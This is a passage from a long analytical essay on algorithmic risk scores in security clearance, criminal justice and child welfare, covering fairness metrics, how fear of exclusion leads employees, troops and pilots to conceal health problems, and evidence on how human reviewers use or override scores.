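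The auditor compares groups on false negatives when the action helps, because the people harmed are those who needed help and did not get it, and on false positives when the action punishes. Under one common tolerance, a group's error rate can be between 0.8 and 1.25 times that of a reference group.

The same score can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose an employer has 1,000 office staff and 1,000 shift workers, and irregular pay, which is normal for shift workers, affects the score.

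| | Office staff | Shift workers |
|---|---|---|
| People with a serious problem | 100 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Missed | 20 | 20 |
| People without a serious problem | 900 | 900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 45 | 180 |
| False negative rate | 20 / 100 = 20% | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 45 / 900 = 5% | 180 / 900 = 20% |

The score passes if a flag leads to a counsellor's call, because a shift worker in trouble is as likely to get the call as an office worker in trouble, and the extra calls to shift workers with no problem are a minor nuisance. But it fails badly if a flag leads to suspension, since a shift worker with no problem is four times as likely to be suspended as an office worker with none. An employer that audits the score for the counselling programme can't rely on that result if it later uses the score for suspensions.

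With a real score, changing the consequence can even change which group its errors harm more. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts have used to predict reoffending. *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter by three of the toolkit's developers, Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, gives the error rates that the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, the score labelled 45 per cent of black defendants high risk, against 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it labelled 28 per cent of black defendants low risk, against 48 per cent of white defendants. If a high-risk label leads to detention, the errors harm black defendants more. If it led to a place in a good treatment programme, the errors would harm white defendants more, because nearly half of those who went on to reoffend would miss out.

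Even when an action is known to be punitive, reviewers must still choose how to measure false positives. The company behind COMPAS argued that ProPublica should have looked only at people labelled high risk. Of these, 37 per cent of black defendants and 41 per cent of white defendants did not reoffend, a much smaller difference than ProPublica's and in the other direction. An innocent defendant who wants to know the chance of a wrong label needs ProPublica's figure, while a judge deciding how far to trust the label needs the company's. When groups have different base rates, an imperfect score generally can't make both figures equal across groups.

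Many actions also mix help and punishment. One of the toolkit's first audits covered a police department's system for predicting which officers were at risk of a harmful encounter with the public. The department planned to offer them training, counselling or other programmes. Although this sounds like support, Saleiro and colleagues checked both kinds of error. Divorced officers and, to a lesser extent, African American officers did worse on false positives, and both groups also did slightly worse on false negatives. Checking both was sensible because an officer singled out as a danger to the public may not welcome the counselling, and an officer the system misses may hurt someone. With most clearance alerts, too, both kinds of error can do harm.

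When help is scarce, an auditor learns little from comparing missed cases across groups. One American city could offer preventive help to only 150 people out of about 400,000 who had repeatedly passed through its criminal justice system, so almost everyone in every group would miss out. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest comparing the share of people in need that the programme reaches in each group. Scarcity also changes the cut-off. If Pruitt's agency has enough counsellors for only 100 calls, the 2 per cent rule is no longer much use, because calling one person means not calling another.

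### High risk and likely benefit

So far, B has been the benefit of acting on a true case, assuming that acting always works. Suppose the counsellor's call solves the problem for only one true case in ten. A solved problem is still worth 50, so the average B falls to 5 and the cut-off rises from 2 per cent to 17 per cent. At 13.9 per cent, even the phone calls now do 95 units more harm than good, although the score is as accurate as before.

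A risk score estimates how likely a bad outcome is if nobody intervenes. It does not show what would prevent it, and many of the best predictors, such as age and past arrests, are things that no programme can change. *Interventions over Predictions* argues that in criminal justice such a score can suggest that a judge should not release someone, but gives little insight into what would improve matters. The paper therefore treats the purpose of these tools as the central ethical question, more than their bias or accuracy.

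The paper also warns against treating a predictor as a cause. Heavy policing of a neighbourhood may produce both more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment will then predict arrest, but a course that makes people less resentful will not reduce arrests while the policing continues. Similarly, if Pruitt missed her shift because she was working a second job to pay off a hospital bill, a warning about attendance would not reduce her debt.

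The paper's remedy is to use machine learning to find promising factors, then test whether changing them changes the outcome, preferably in randomised experiments. This is slow, and some people object to withholding a service from a vulnerable control group. The paper argues that medicine faces the same difficulty and still requires trials of new drugs. I find that persuasive for support programmes with unproven benefits, but much less so for suspensions, where an experiment would mean excluding people at random.

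Sometimes a decision-maker needs only a prediction. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) contrast deciding whether to carry an umbrella with deciding whether to prescribe a drug. Everyone knows what an umbrella does, so a forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to carry one. A doctor needs to know whether the patient will do better with the drug than without it, and a forecast of how ill the patient will become does not show that.

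An agency can choose to help the people with the highest risk if it does nothing, or the people whose risk would fall furthest if it acted. These groups match only if the people at highest risk also benefit most, and sometimes they don't. An American programme scored unemployed people by how long they were likely to claim benefits and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. A 2003 study that Liu and colleagues describe found that the predicted length of a claim was in general unrelated to how much the services helped.

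Their own example from Cook County, Illinois, is less clear-cut. The county recommended supervised release, which there meant electronic monitoring, for defendants above a certain risk. Supervision seemed to prevent somewhat more missed court dates among riskier defendants, as the county's rule assumed. But the estimated effect was larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for black or white Hispanic defendants with similar risk scores. Liu and colleagues consider this finding too preliminary to base a policy on, but it suggests that a single risk cut-off could impose the same monitoring on two people and help one of them much less.

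There are still good reasons to choose by risk. Many people believe that help should go first to those who are worst off, even if others would gain more from it. Risk is also far easier to estimate than benefit. If the help is strong enough to work for nearly everyone, the situation resembles the umbrella case. Liu and colleagues suggest that a large cash payment to people on the verge of homelessness might be this effective.

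Even in such cases, finding the right people does not ensure that the help works. Mashiat, DiChristofano and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Eviction Prediction*, simulated caseworkers visiting rental properties in St. Louis. Those who followed a risk score reached 8.5 per cent more eviction-prone properties in the same time than those who went by neighbourhood. The simulation did not test whether a visit would have kept anyone in their home.

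### Triage scores

In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose a score that accounts for the effect of acting. They study pretrial decisions, in which a judge either releases a defendant or demands cash bail, and sort defendants into four types.

| Type | If released | If the judge demands bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
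| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

Bail prevents an arrest only for the "preventable" type. A risk score is based only on the middle column, so it cannot distinguish "preventable" from "hopeless", or "safe" from "backlash". Pruitt could belong to any of the four types. She would be a backlash case if she could manage her debt while working but would become desperate for money if suspended.

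A triage score estimates the chance that a person belongs to each type. The decision-maker then assigns a value to each decision for each type, using the formula

value of a decision = u(what happens under it) + ũ(what would have happened under the alternative)

The first term is the ordinary loss or benefit. The second allows for regret, such as having demanded bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. With more than two options, the formula adds a regret term for each alternative. The best decision has the highest value after weighting each type by its probability.

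Leaving regret aside, the calculation is short. Imai and colleagues set the cost of a new arrest after release at 1. Call the cost of bail itself c, and the cost of a new arrest after bail k. The judge should then demand bail when

(chance of arrest if released) − k × (chance of arrest if bailed) > c

Setting k to 0 gives the ordinary risk score, which in effect ignores the harm of an arrest after bail. Setting k to 1 treats the two arrests as equally bad, so the left-hand side becomes the reduction in risk that bail achieves. Suppose c is 0.2 and two defendants each have a 40 per cent chance of arrest if released. Bail would cut the first defendant's chance to 10 per cent and leave the second's unchanged. The judge demands bail from both if k is 0, but only from the first if k is 1, because bail reduces the first defendant's risk by 0.3, which is more than c, and doesn't reduce the second's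 at all.

The rule at the start of this section is the special case where k = 0. If r is the regret from demanding bail needlessly, the judge should demand bail when the chance of arrest exceeds (c + r) / (1 + r). This equals C / (B + C), where B = 1 − c and C = c + r.

Imai and colleagues applied the method to 9,855 first arrests from a randomised trial in four Utah counties, where some judges' files included a pretrial risk score and others did not. They compared results under many values for the costs and for regret. In one comparison, they held the cost of bail fixed, assumed a little regret, and raised the cost of a missed court date after bail from zero. The best policy they could find then recommended substantially less bail than the policy based on risk alone. Their assumptions also affected whether judges appeared to decide better with or without the risk score. When regret was small,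 judges generally appeared to do better with the score, because those without it were harsher, but this advantage shrank as regret increased.

These results show how much the choice of values matters, but Imai and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers and did not build a working triage score. Because their formula adds the two terms separately, it can slightly penalise a judge for releasing a safe defendant when bail would have turned out well too. The researchers accept this drawback because nobody can observe the same defendant both released and bailed, so the data could not identify the average value of a policy without keeping the terms separate.

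The method also depends on knowing why judges decided as they did. In Utah, judges decided from paper files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files, so they could plausibly compare similar defendants who had received different decisions. Clearance decisions would be harder to study because agencies rarely learn what a suspended employee would have done with continued access, and spies are so rare that even a very large study might not include one.

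Debt is common enough that an agency can study how a phone call affects it. If the agency has 575 alerts and enough counsellors for 200 calls, it could choose the 200 by lottery and, six months later, compare the debts of the people who were called with the debts of those who weren't. This would give it an estimate of B for the call, at least for debt, without suspending anyone.

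## How fear of exclusion makes people hide problems

A counsellor can call Joan Pruitt about her debt because a credit check found it. If the debt has also made her depressed, no routine record check will show that. An agency depends on employees, or the people around them, to report such problems, and whatever they say could reach an adjudicator as well as a counsellor.

### When it pays to keep quiet

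Suppose Pruitt is depressed and is deciding whether to tell anyone at work. Let h be the good that help would do her, L the harm of losing her career, and d the amount by which speaking up raises her chance of losing it. If she thinks only of her own interests, she should speak up when

**h > dL**

If she values help at 50 and her career at 2,500, she will keep quiet once she believes speaking up raises her risk of losing that career by more than 2 percentage points. If nothing she said could reach an adjudicator, d would be zero and she would have no career reason to keep quiet. The value of d could even be negative, since an untreated illness may get worse and she may lose the job anyway.

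When a person's problem is more serious, help would do more good, but the risk of exclusion is also greater. If the risk grows faster than the benefit, the people who most need help have the strongest reason to hide their problems.

### Ninety police officers

*Mental health screening amongst police officers* (Marshall, Milligan-Saville and colleagues, 2021) compared what Australian officers told their employer with what the same officers told outsiders. Police psychologists first invited officers to complete the force's voluntary online screening survey. It was not anonymous, and the officers knew that a psychologist might offer assessment and counselling to anyone with significant symptoms. Within six weeks, university researchers sent them a second survey and promised that the employer would see no identifiable answers. Both surveys included the same 21 questions about depression, anxiety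 and stress, and the same four about post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Of the 694 eligible officers, 90 completed both.

On average, these 90 officers declared to their employer only 76.3 per cent of the symptoms they declared to the researchers.

| Group | Officers | Share of symptoms declared to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Constables and senior constables | 23 | 64.9% |
| Sergeants and senior sergeants | 29 | 79.3% |
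| Inspectors and superintendents | 20 | 81.6% |
| Third with the mildest symptoms | 32 | 84.1% |
| Middle third | 28 | 73.8% |
| Third with the most severe symptoms | 30 | 70.3% |

Eighteen officers did not give their rank. Men and women held back about equally, and age made little difference. The gap was clear for anxiety and PTSD, but small enough to be due to chance for depression and stress.

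The officers held back even though the programme offered only support. They may have doubted that the information would stay within the programme. Marshall and colleagues suggest that senior officers were more open because their jobs were more secure. This fits the idea that people were protecting their careers, but the researchers did not ask anyone why they answered as they did.

Everyone took the employer's survey first. Answering it may have made officers more aware of their symptoms, which would have raised their scores on the second survey even if they had answered the first honestly. Marshall and colleagues also think the 90 officers who chose to answer two surveys about mental health are probably more comfortable with the subject than other officers, in which case the force as a whole would hide more. The study also can't separate the effect of who was asking from the effect of confidentiality.

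The finding about severity needs extra caution. If the researchers sorted officers by their answers to the second survey, the most severe third would include some who happened to take it in a bad week. These officers would look as if they hid symptoms on the first survey, even if they had answered both honestly.

### Why a lower cut-off does not repair the score

Marshall and colleagues conclude that acting at a lower score will not correct for under-reporting, because the amount people under-report depends on how ill they are.

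Suppose a force wants to find every officer whose true score is at least 40. If all officers declared exactly 76.3 per cent of their symptoms, it could find them by lowering the cut-off from 40 to 30.5. The different averages in the table make this adjustment less exact, but it can still work. An officer with a true score of 40 who declares 70.3 per cent still reports 28, well above the 17 reported by an officer with a true score of 20 who declares 84.1 per cent.

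The larger obstacle is how much officers with similar symptoms differ in what they declare. The margin of error for the most severe third implies a standard deviation of roughly 27 percentage points between individuals. So of two officers with a true score of 40, one might report 39 and the other 17. To catch the second, the force would need a cut-off of 17, which would also flag officers who honestly report scores as low as 17, less than half the level it is looking for.

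The agency with 10,000 staff, whose score flagged 80 of 100 true cases and 495 other people, would have the same problem. If the score relies on what staff disclose, and fear of suspension cuts the true cases it flags from 80 to 40, it would still flag the other 495, because they have no serious problem to hide.

| | Without fear | With fear |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 80 | 40 |
| True cases missed | 20 | 60 |
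| False positives | 495 | 495 |
| Share of those flagged who are true cases | 13.9% | 7.5% |
| Net result of a support call to everyone flagged | +3,505 | +1,505 |
| Net result of suspending everyone flagged | −8,375 | −10,375 |

The agency might not notice, because its alerts fall only from 575 to 535, and a manager could take that 7 per cent drop as a sign that the workforce was healthier. If the 40 people now hiding problems score like everyone else, the agency would have to flag about half of the remaining 9,465 staff to find 20 of them.

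Concealment also weakens the case for suspending only the people with the highest scores. In the original example, suspending the top 40 produced a gain of 800 compared with doing nothing. If the threat of suspension causes this much concealment, the support programme loses 2,000, and the suspensions will catch fewer true cases.

The halving is an assumption. The police officers withheld about a quarter of their symptoms, but that figure doesn't show how many officers would have dropped below a given cut-off. Scores also differ in how much they depend on disclosure. A lender reports Pruitt's debt whether or not she is afraid, but a questionnaire about her mood is accurate only if her answers are.

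### British and American troops

Fear, Seddon and colleagues surveyed British military personnel in Iraq in early 2009 for *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (2012). Every second person was asked for identifying details such as name and service number, while the others answered anonymously. Of the 612 people approached, 611 took part. Among those who answered anonymously, 4.8 per cent had probable PTSD, compared with 1.7 per cent of those who gave their names.

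Each person answered only once, so the order of the surveys cannot explain this difference, though it might for the police. But the percentages represent 15 and 5 people, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. For common mental disorders the figures were 22.9 and 18.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers had promised both groups that commanders would not see their answers and that nobody would be referred for care. Even so, some people apparently held back when the form had a space for their name, and fear for their careers may not have been the main reason. About 41 per cent of each group agreed that seeking help would affect their career. But the anonymous group was more willing to say that it would be embarrassing (41.6 against 32.5 per cent) or that others would see them as weak (46.6 against 34.2 per cent). If shame explains much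 of this reluctance, changing the rules on exclusion will remove only part of it.

American personnel complete a health form before they deploy, and their answers can affect whether they go. Nevin (2009), in *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis*, checked the forms of people sent to Afghanistan in 2007 against their medical records. Of these people, 465 had both a completed form and a mental health diagnosis from the previous year. Only 224 of them, or 48.2 per cent, reported on the form that they had sought mental health counselling or care in that year.

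That figure probably makes troops look less honest than they were. The study included only people who had deployed, so it left out anyone who stayed home because they answered yes. Some of those who answered no may also have believed they were telling the truth, for instance if a doctor recorded the diagnosis during a visit about something else. The results also give little support to the idea that the most seriously ill hide the most. Of the seven people with a form on file who had been in hospital mainly for a mental disorder, six answered yes, but seven is a very small number and a hospital stay is hard to conceal.

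Nevin suggested software that would screen electronic health records automatically. It would have found all 465 people, because the study found them the same way. But those records depend on people going to a doctor. If troops knew that software would report every diagnosis to the people deciding on deployment, some would presumably avoid treatment, rather than get treated and hide it on a form.

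### Pilots who avoid doctors

Pilots have a similar reason to stay away from doctors, because they cannot fly without a medical certificate. *Flying Under the Radar* (Pitts and Faulconer, 2023) describes a 2022 survey of 3,765 civilian pilots in the United States by Billy Hoffman and colleagues. More than 56 per cent reported avoiding health care in at least one way, such as flying with a new symptom they thought a doctor should look at or leaving a prescribed medicine off a form. Nearly 46 per cent had withheld information from a health-care provider for fear of losing their certificate.

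In a related analysis of 264 military pilots, 190 (72 per cent) reported avoiding care, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Eighty-nine had flown with a symptom they thought probably needed a doctor. Hoffman told the magazine that many military pilots worry less about a temporary grounding than about a cautious bureaucracy that may never let them fly again. The problem also exists in Canada, where 55 per cent of pilots in another study reported avoiding care.

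These percentages do not show how many pilots are unsafe. An unreported ache counts as avoidance just as a concealed heart condition does, and pilots with a grievance against the medical rules may be more likely to respond. Pitts and Faulconer's own survey has the same weakness, since about a tenth of the 2,452 student pilots they invited at one university responded. Of the 256 whose answers they used, 67.7 per cent had worried about seeking mental health care because of their certificate, and 29.3 per cent had withheld mental health information from an aviation doctor.

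A different kind of evidence does not depend on volunteers. Pitts and Faulconer cite a 2007 government report on roughly 40,000 pilots, 8 per cent of whom were receiving Social Security benefits for conditions that would disqualify them from flying. Many had apparently told the agency that pays for an illness and not the one that grounds people for it. (Some may instead have exaggerated the illness to get the benefit.)

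Pilots who hide an illness can endanger their passengers. The co-pilot who deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner in the Alps in 2015 had not told the airline that he was suffering from depression. One could conclude from his case that airlines should screen pilots more strictly, or that pilots should have less to fear from admitting an illness. Stricter screening by questionnaire would do little to catch a pilot who was already prepared to lie.

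### What DCSA's figures count

DCSA says that clearance holders are mistaken to fear mental health treatment, and it has published figures on eleven years of decisions up to 2023 to support this. Official and press accounts have muddled these figures. A DCSA fact sheet (2024) gives the exact counts, and DCSA's *Behavioral mental health treatment not an automatic disqualifier for security clearance* (2025) explains what most of them mean.

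| Count | What it covers | Share of all decisions | Share of decisions with a psychological concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,707,459 | All decisions on eligibility ("adjudicative actions") | 100% | – |
| 142,336 | Decisions that involved a psychological concern | 1.8% | 100% |
| 1,165 | People denied or stripped of eligibility over a psychological concern and at least one other | 0.015% | 0.82% |
| 178 | People sent a statement of reasons or letter of determination on psychological grounds alone | 0.002% | 0.13% |

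The U.S. Department of War's *Get the Facts About Mental Health and Security Clearances* describes the 1,165 cases as ".01% of cases that resulted in denials or revocations", but the correct denominator is all 7.7 million decisions, including approvals. If 1,165 were 0.01 per cent of denials and revocations alone, there would have been 11.65 million of them, more than the total number of decisions. DCSA's figures leave out the total number of denials, so a reader cannot use them to work out what share of denials involved mental health.

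There is a smaller discrepancy in reports of an earlier count. DCSA's *Mental Health and your Security Clearance Eligibility* (2022) reported 62 denials or revocations for psychological concerns among 5.4 million decisions, or 0.00115 per cent. Military Times' *Mental health doesn't cost troops security clearances, data shows* (2023) gave the number as 68 but used the percentage calculated from 62.

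The later count of 178 covers more years than the earlier count of 62, and it includes people who received a statement of reasons but may have replied and kept their clearances. The rise therefore does not mean that DCSA has become harsher.

The most useful figure for somebody in Pruitt's position is the 0.82 per cent, or 0.94 per cent if all 178 lost their cases too. Dividing by 7.7 million makes the risk look tiny mainly because most of those decisions had nothing to do with mental health. Even 0.94 per cent is slightly too low, because one person can be the subject of several of the 142,336 decisions. The risk is still well under the 2 points at which Pruitt would keep quiet. Anyone who believes that a course of therapy ends a career should find these numbers reassuring.

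DCSA also argues that staying silent is riskier. None of the denials or revocations were based solely on a person having sought care. The reason was generally another problem, such as ignoring medical advice or not getting help that was clearly needed. Adjudicators count treatment as a sign of good judgment.

### Why a rare denial can still deter

Pruitt's risk of denial is higher than average, because the 142,336 decisions include people whose only concern was a mild depression years ago, and someone with a recent breakdown is at greater risk than they are. The average also covers only people whose problems DCSA knew about. If those with the most to lose are the most likely to hide their problems, the denial rate among people who come forward will be lower than the rate those in hiding would face if they came forward too.

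People fear what care will reveal, so it is also little comfort that nobody lost a clearance solely for seeking it. After Pruitt reports a condition, an investigator may ask for her doctor's opinion and a summary or copy of her medical records, and may ask her to see a government-approved evaluator. DCSA also lists non-compliance with recommended treatment as a possible security concern. If Pruitt sees a psychiatrist and then decides against the medicine, she may have created a problem she would have avoided by never making the appointment. DCSA's answer is that avoiding necessary care is a concern too, but it can act on that concern only if it learns that someone is avoiding care.

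The 1,165 and the 178 also leave out some people who may suffer, including those whose access an agency suspended for a few months and then restored, and applicants whose employers gave up waiting. A technician who has watched a colleague go through either of these will probably give it more weight than a percentage in a fact sheet.

DCSA's figures omit people who never sought care, reported a problem or applied for a clearance. An agency could truthfully report that it had never denied an applicant with depression if it had frightened them all away. Some people who stay away may be right to do so, because the work would make them ill or they would be a danger in it. The figures don't measure how many people stay away or how many of them are right to. An anonymous survey of clearance holders, like the ones Hoffman's team ran for pilots, could at least estimate how many avoid care and why.

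Asking for less information would also reduce the fear. According to the U.S. Department of War, the new Personnel Vetting Questionnaire limits its questions on psychological health to hospital stays and treatment in the past five years, while the old form asked about a person's whole life. A 30-year-old applicant who had therapy at 19 would no longer have to decide whether to mention it, but investigators will miss some old illnesses that could return.

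### What American aviation is changing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American pilots, says it ultimately denies a certificate to about 0.1 per cent of applicants who disclose a health issue, according to Ryan's *FAA Gives AMEs More Authority on Mental Health Medical Renewals* (2026). Yet over half the pilots in Hoffman's survey said they had avoided care. The two findings are compatible because a pilot who eventually gets the certificate back may first spend months unable to work.

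Recent reforms therefore focus on the process rather than the few final refusals. Pilots with anxiety or depression usually need a special authorisation from the FAA. The agency must grant the first one itself. Since 29 July 2026, however, an aviation medical examiner (a doctor the FAA authorises to examine pilots) has then been able to renew the certificate of a pilot in the new scheme without sending the case back. The examiner must still refer the case to the FAA if new symptoms appear, the condition worsens or the pilot develops a substance-use disorder. In most antidepressant cases, the FAA has also stopped requiring a report from the airline's chief pilot, so pilots can seek authorisation without involving a boss.

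These changes help pilots who have already come forward the most. A pilot considering disclosing depression for the first time still faces a full FAA review, although later renewals should be easier. The FAA has increased its medical officers from 52 to 78, according to a government report cited by Ryan (2026) in *FAA Outlines Plans to Streamline Pilot Medical Certification*. The added staff may shorten the wait for that first review.

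Congress is considering broader changes. In late September 2026, the Senate unanimously passed the John A. Hauser Mental Health in Aviation Act, named after a student pilot who died by suicide in 2021. In a letter, he described his depression, his wish for treatment and how much flying meant to him. The House of Representatives had passed its own version a year earlier, but the Senate amended the text, so the House must act again before the bill can go to the president (Ryan, 2026, *Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill*).

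The Senate's version would give the FAA 18 months to update its medical rules. The agency would have to review regularly whether it could accept more medicines and treatments and let specially trained examiners issue more certificates themselves. It would also have two years to adopt the applicable recommendations of a 2024 expert committee on mental health or explain to Congress why it had not. The bill authorises up to $15 million a year through fiscal year 2028, partly to train examiners and reduce the backlog.

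Waiting periods after taking medicine are another deterrent, especially when a pilot cannot find out beforehand how long they will last. The Aviation Medication Transparency Act, which the Senate passed at the same time, would require the FAA to publish a guide to medicines that are compatible with flying, including the periods for which pilots may need to limit or stop their duties. The guide would not in itself shorten these periods, but a pilot could look them up before starting treatment or telling anyone.

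If these reforms work, the number of pilots who declare depression should go up, at least at first. To tell whether more pilots were ill or more were being honest, the FAA would need to compare those declarations with anonymous surveys from before and after the reforms.

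## What human reviewers change in practice

Someone who discloses a problem at work trusts the officials who will read about it. Agencies encourage that trust by promising that a person, rather than software, will make the final decision. "Human review" can mean any of four jobs, and a reviewer may do one well and another badly.

| Job | Example from Pruitt's case | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
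| Catching wrong scores | The analyst notices that the debt belongs to a different Joan Pruitt | Reviewers overturn most wrong scores and few correct ones |
| Adding facts | The analyst learns that the debt came from a hospital bill | Decisions are more accurate than the score or the reviewer would be alone |
| Showing mercy | The adjudicator sees a real risk but gives her a year to repay | People in similar circumstances get similar mercy, for reasons the agency would defend in public |
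| Carrying responsibility | A named official signs the decision and answers for it | The official had the power to decide otherwise, and somebody corrects mistakes |

Most research measures accuracy, so it covers errors and missing facts much better than mercy or responsibility. An adjudicator who gives Pruitt a second chance may make the agency's predictions less accurate and still be doing the job well.

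### Green's critique

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress the reviewer's discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that people are bad at telling when an automated suggestion is wrong, so review does not fix a poor tool. The promise of review still reassures lawmakers and the public, so agencies can keep tools they would otherwise have to improve or abandon.

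Green's best example is a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending. The court let judges consider the score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useful only if it is allowed to change some sentences, and that the judge's freedom to ignore it is not enough to justify those changes.

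Green also thinks review puts responsibility on the wrong people. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, and the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief himself had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective should have investigated more carefully, but had not chosen to buy a system with that record.

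Some of Green's evidence comes from experiments he ran with Yiling Chen, in which members of the public predicted how criminal defendants would behave. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, summarises the 2019 results. Participants who saw a risk score made better predictions than those who did not, but worse ones than the score alone, so their departures from the score must have reduced accuracy on balance. The score reduced false positives for both black and white defendants, but its influence on predictions about high-risk defendants differed by race.

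### The Wisconsin trial

A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, then provided a test with real decisions. After an arrest, a judge there either releases the defendant on a signature or demands cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the same score as in the Utah trial, uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these estimates into a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw the PSA. The researchers knew the recommendation in every case, so they could also compare it with decisions made without it.

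| | Judge did not see the score (943 cases) | Judge saw the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and score both chose release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge and score both chose bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge chose release, score recommended bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose bail, score recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| **Total agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |
| **Total cash bail** | **25.2%** | **25.6%** |

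Judges agreed with the score in 70 per cent of cases without seeing it. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), and the overall use of bail hardly changed. An auditor who knew only the 75.5 per cent agreement rate among judges who saw the score might conclude that they were following it in three out of four cases, when most of that agreement would have occurred anyway.

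Measuring accuracy was harder, because nobody can observe how a defendant who received cash bail would have behaved if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues solved this problem by using the random assignment, which should have put about the same share of people who would behave well on release into each half of the trial. The researchers could count how many of these people the judges released without bail. If judges who saw the score released more of them, they must have demanded bail from fewer. The comparison therefore gives the change in false positives, although nobody can say which defendants were false positives.

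The score did not significantly change how often judges made mistakes. If it altered only about one decision in eighteen, as the rise in agreement suggests, it had little room to do so. The judges, with or without the score, also made fewer mistakes than the score alone would have made about missed court dates and violent crime. The score would have demanded bail from more people who did not need it. (Replacing the judge with a language model also gave worse results, but the model dates from 2024 or earlier, so this is weak evidence about current ones.)

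These findings support half of Green's argument. Giving judges a score did not improve their decisions, but their departures from the score were not harmful overall, unlike those in the laboratory.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, found tentative signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the later results showed no effect on error rates, regardless of gender or race. Both findings could be true, since a score can change who receives bail without changing how often judges make mistakes.

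### Overrides that punish

Judges in Utah disagreed with the same score far more often, and in the opposite direction. Imai and colleagues report that when judges did not see the score, 52.7 per cent of all cases ended in cash bail despite a recommendation to release, and only 5.0 per cent ended in release despite a recommendation against it. When judges saw the score, the figures were 46.1 and 5.6 per cent.

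Agreement therefore rose from about 42 to 48 per cent, much the same increase as in Wisconsin. When the score recommended release, judges who had not seen it demanded bail from about 80 per cent of defendants, and judges who had seen it demanded bail from about 72 per cent.

When judges in Dane County disagreed with the score, they spared the defendant bail about seven times in ten, while judges in Utah who disagreed imposed it about nine times in ten. Reviewers can therefore use the freedom to override a score to punish as well as to protect, and a policy that only guarantees this freedom does not determine which they will do. A Utah defendant with a low score would have had a better chance of avoiding bail with a judge who followed the score.

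### Why laboratory and field results differ

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence among judges of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough checking. Judges often overrode automated suggestions, and the influence of Virginia's sentencing risk score declined over time. A combined analysis of 22 earlier studies did find somewhat less imprisonment where courts had introduced risk scores, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

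An override that looks like a mistake in a laboratory study may be a reasonable decision in court. Laboratory participants usually receive the same few facts as the algorithm, so they can improve on it only by using those facts better. A judge may have other information, such as a threat described in the police report. Experimenters also pay participants to predict accurately, whereas a sentencing judge has to consider what the offender deserves as well.

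The effects found in the laboratory were also smaller than the debate about them suggests. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

How people respond to algorithmic advice also depends on the task. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, note that much of the research on automation bias concerns cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control, where a person could in principle find the correct answer. People who forecast human behaviour more often show the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, and ignore advice after seeing it fail.

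In security clearance, an analyst checks whether a debt is Pruitt's, which is a question of fact, and an adjudicator forecasts whether the debt makes her a danger. Automation bias may therefore be a greater problem for the analyst, who also lacks a judge's independence and public visibility. Experiments suggest that people rely on automation less blindly when they must answer for their decisions, and more blindly when they are short of time. Findings about judges therefore offer little reassurance about an analyst with a long queue of alerts.

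### A fault at a child-welfare hotline

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a score from 1 to 20 has helped them decide. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says the score is meant to support professional judgment, not replace it. Many agencies make similar claims, but a technical fault in Allegheny County allowed researchers to test this one.

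The version they studied estimated each child's chance of being removed from the home and chance of being reported to the hotline again. Staff saw the highest score of any child in the case. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the call screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the software calculated scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. Most of the scores were still close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

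Having information that did not depend on the score probably helped screeners. They had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records themselves. A screener who found a long history in the records but saw a low score had reason to doubt the score.

The researchers measured mistakes against the score the software should have produced, not against what later happened to the child. This comparison could not reveal a flaw in the statistical model, because such a flaw would have affected the displayed and recalculated scores alike. Not all the differences were faults. Some arose because information about a case, such as which adult was the suspected abuser, had changed before the researchers recalculated the score. The study is good evidence that experienced staff can notice some bad inputs, but much weaker evidence that they would notice a score that predicts the wrong thing.

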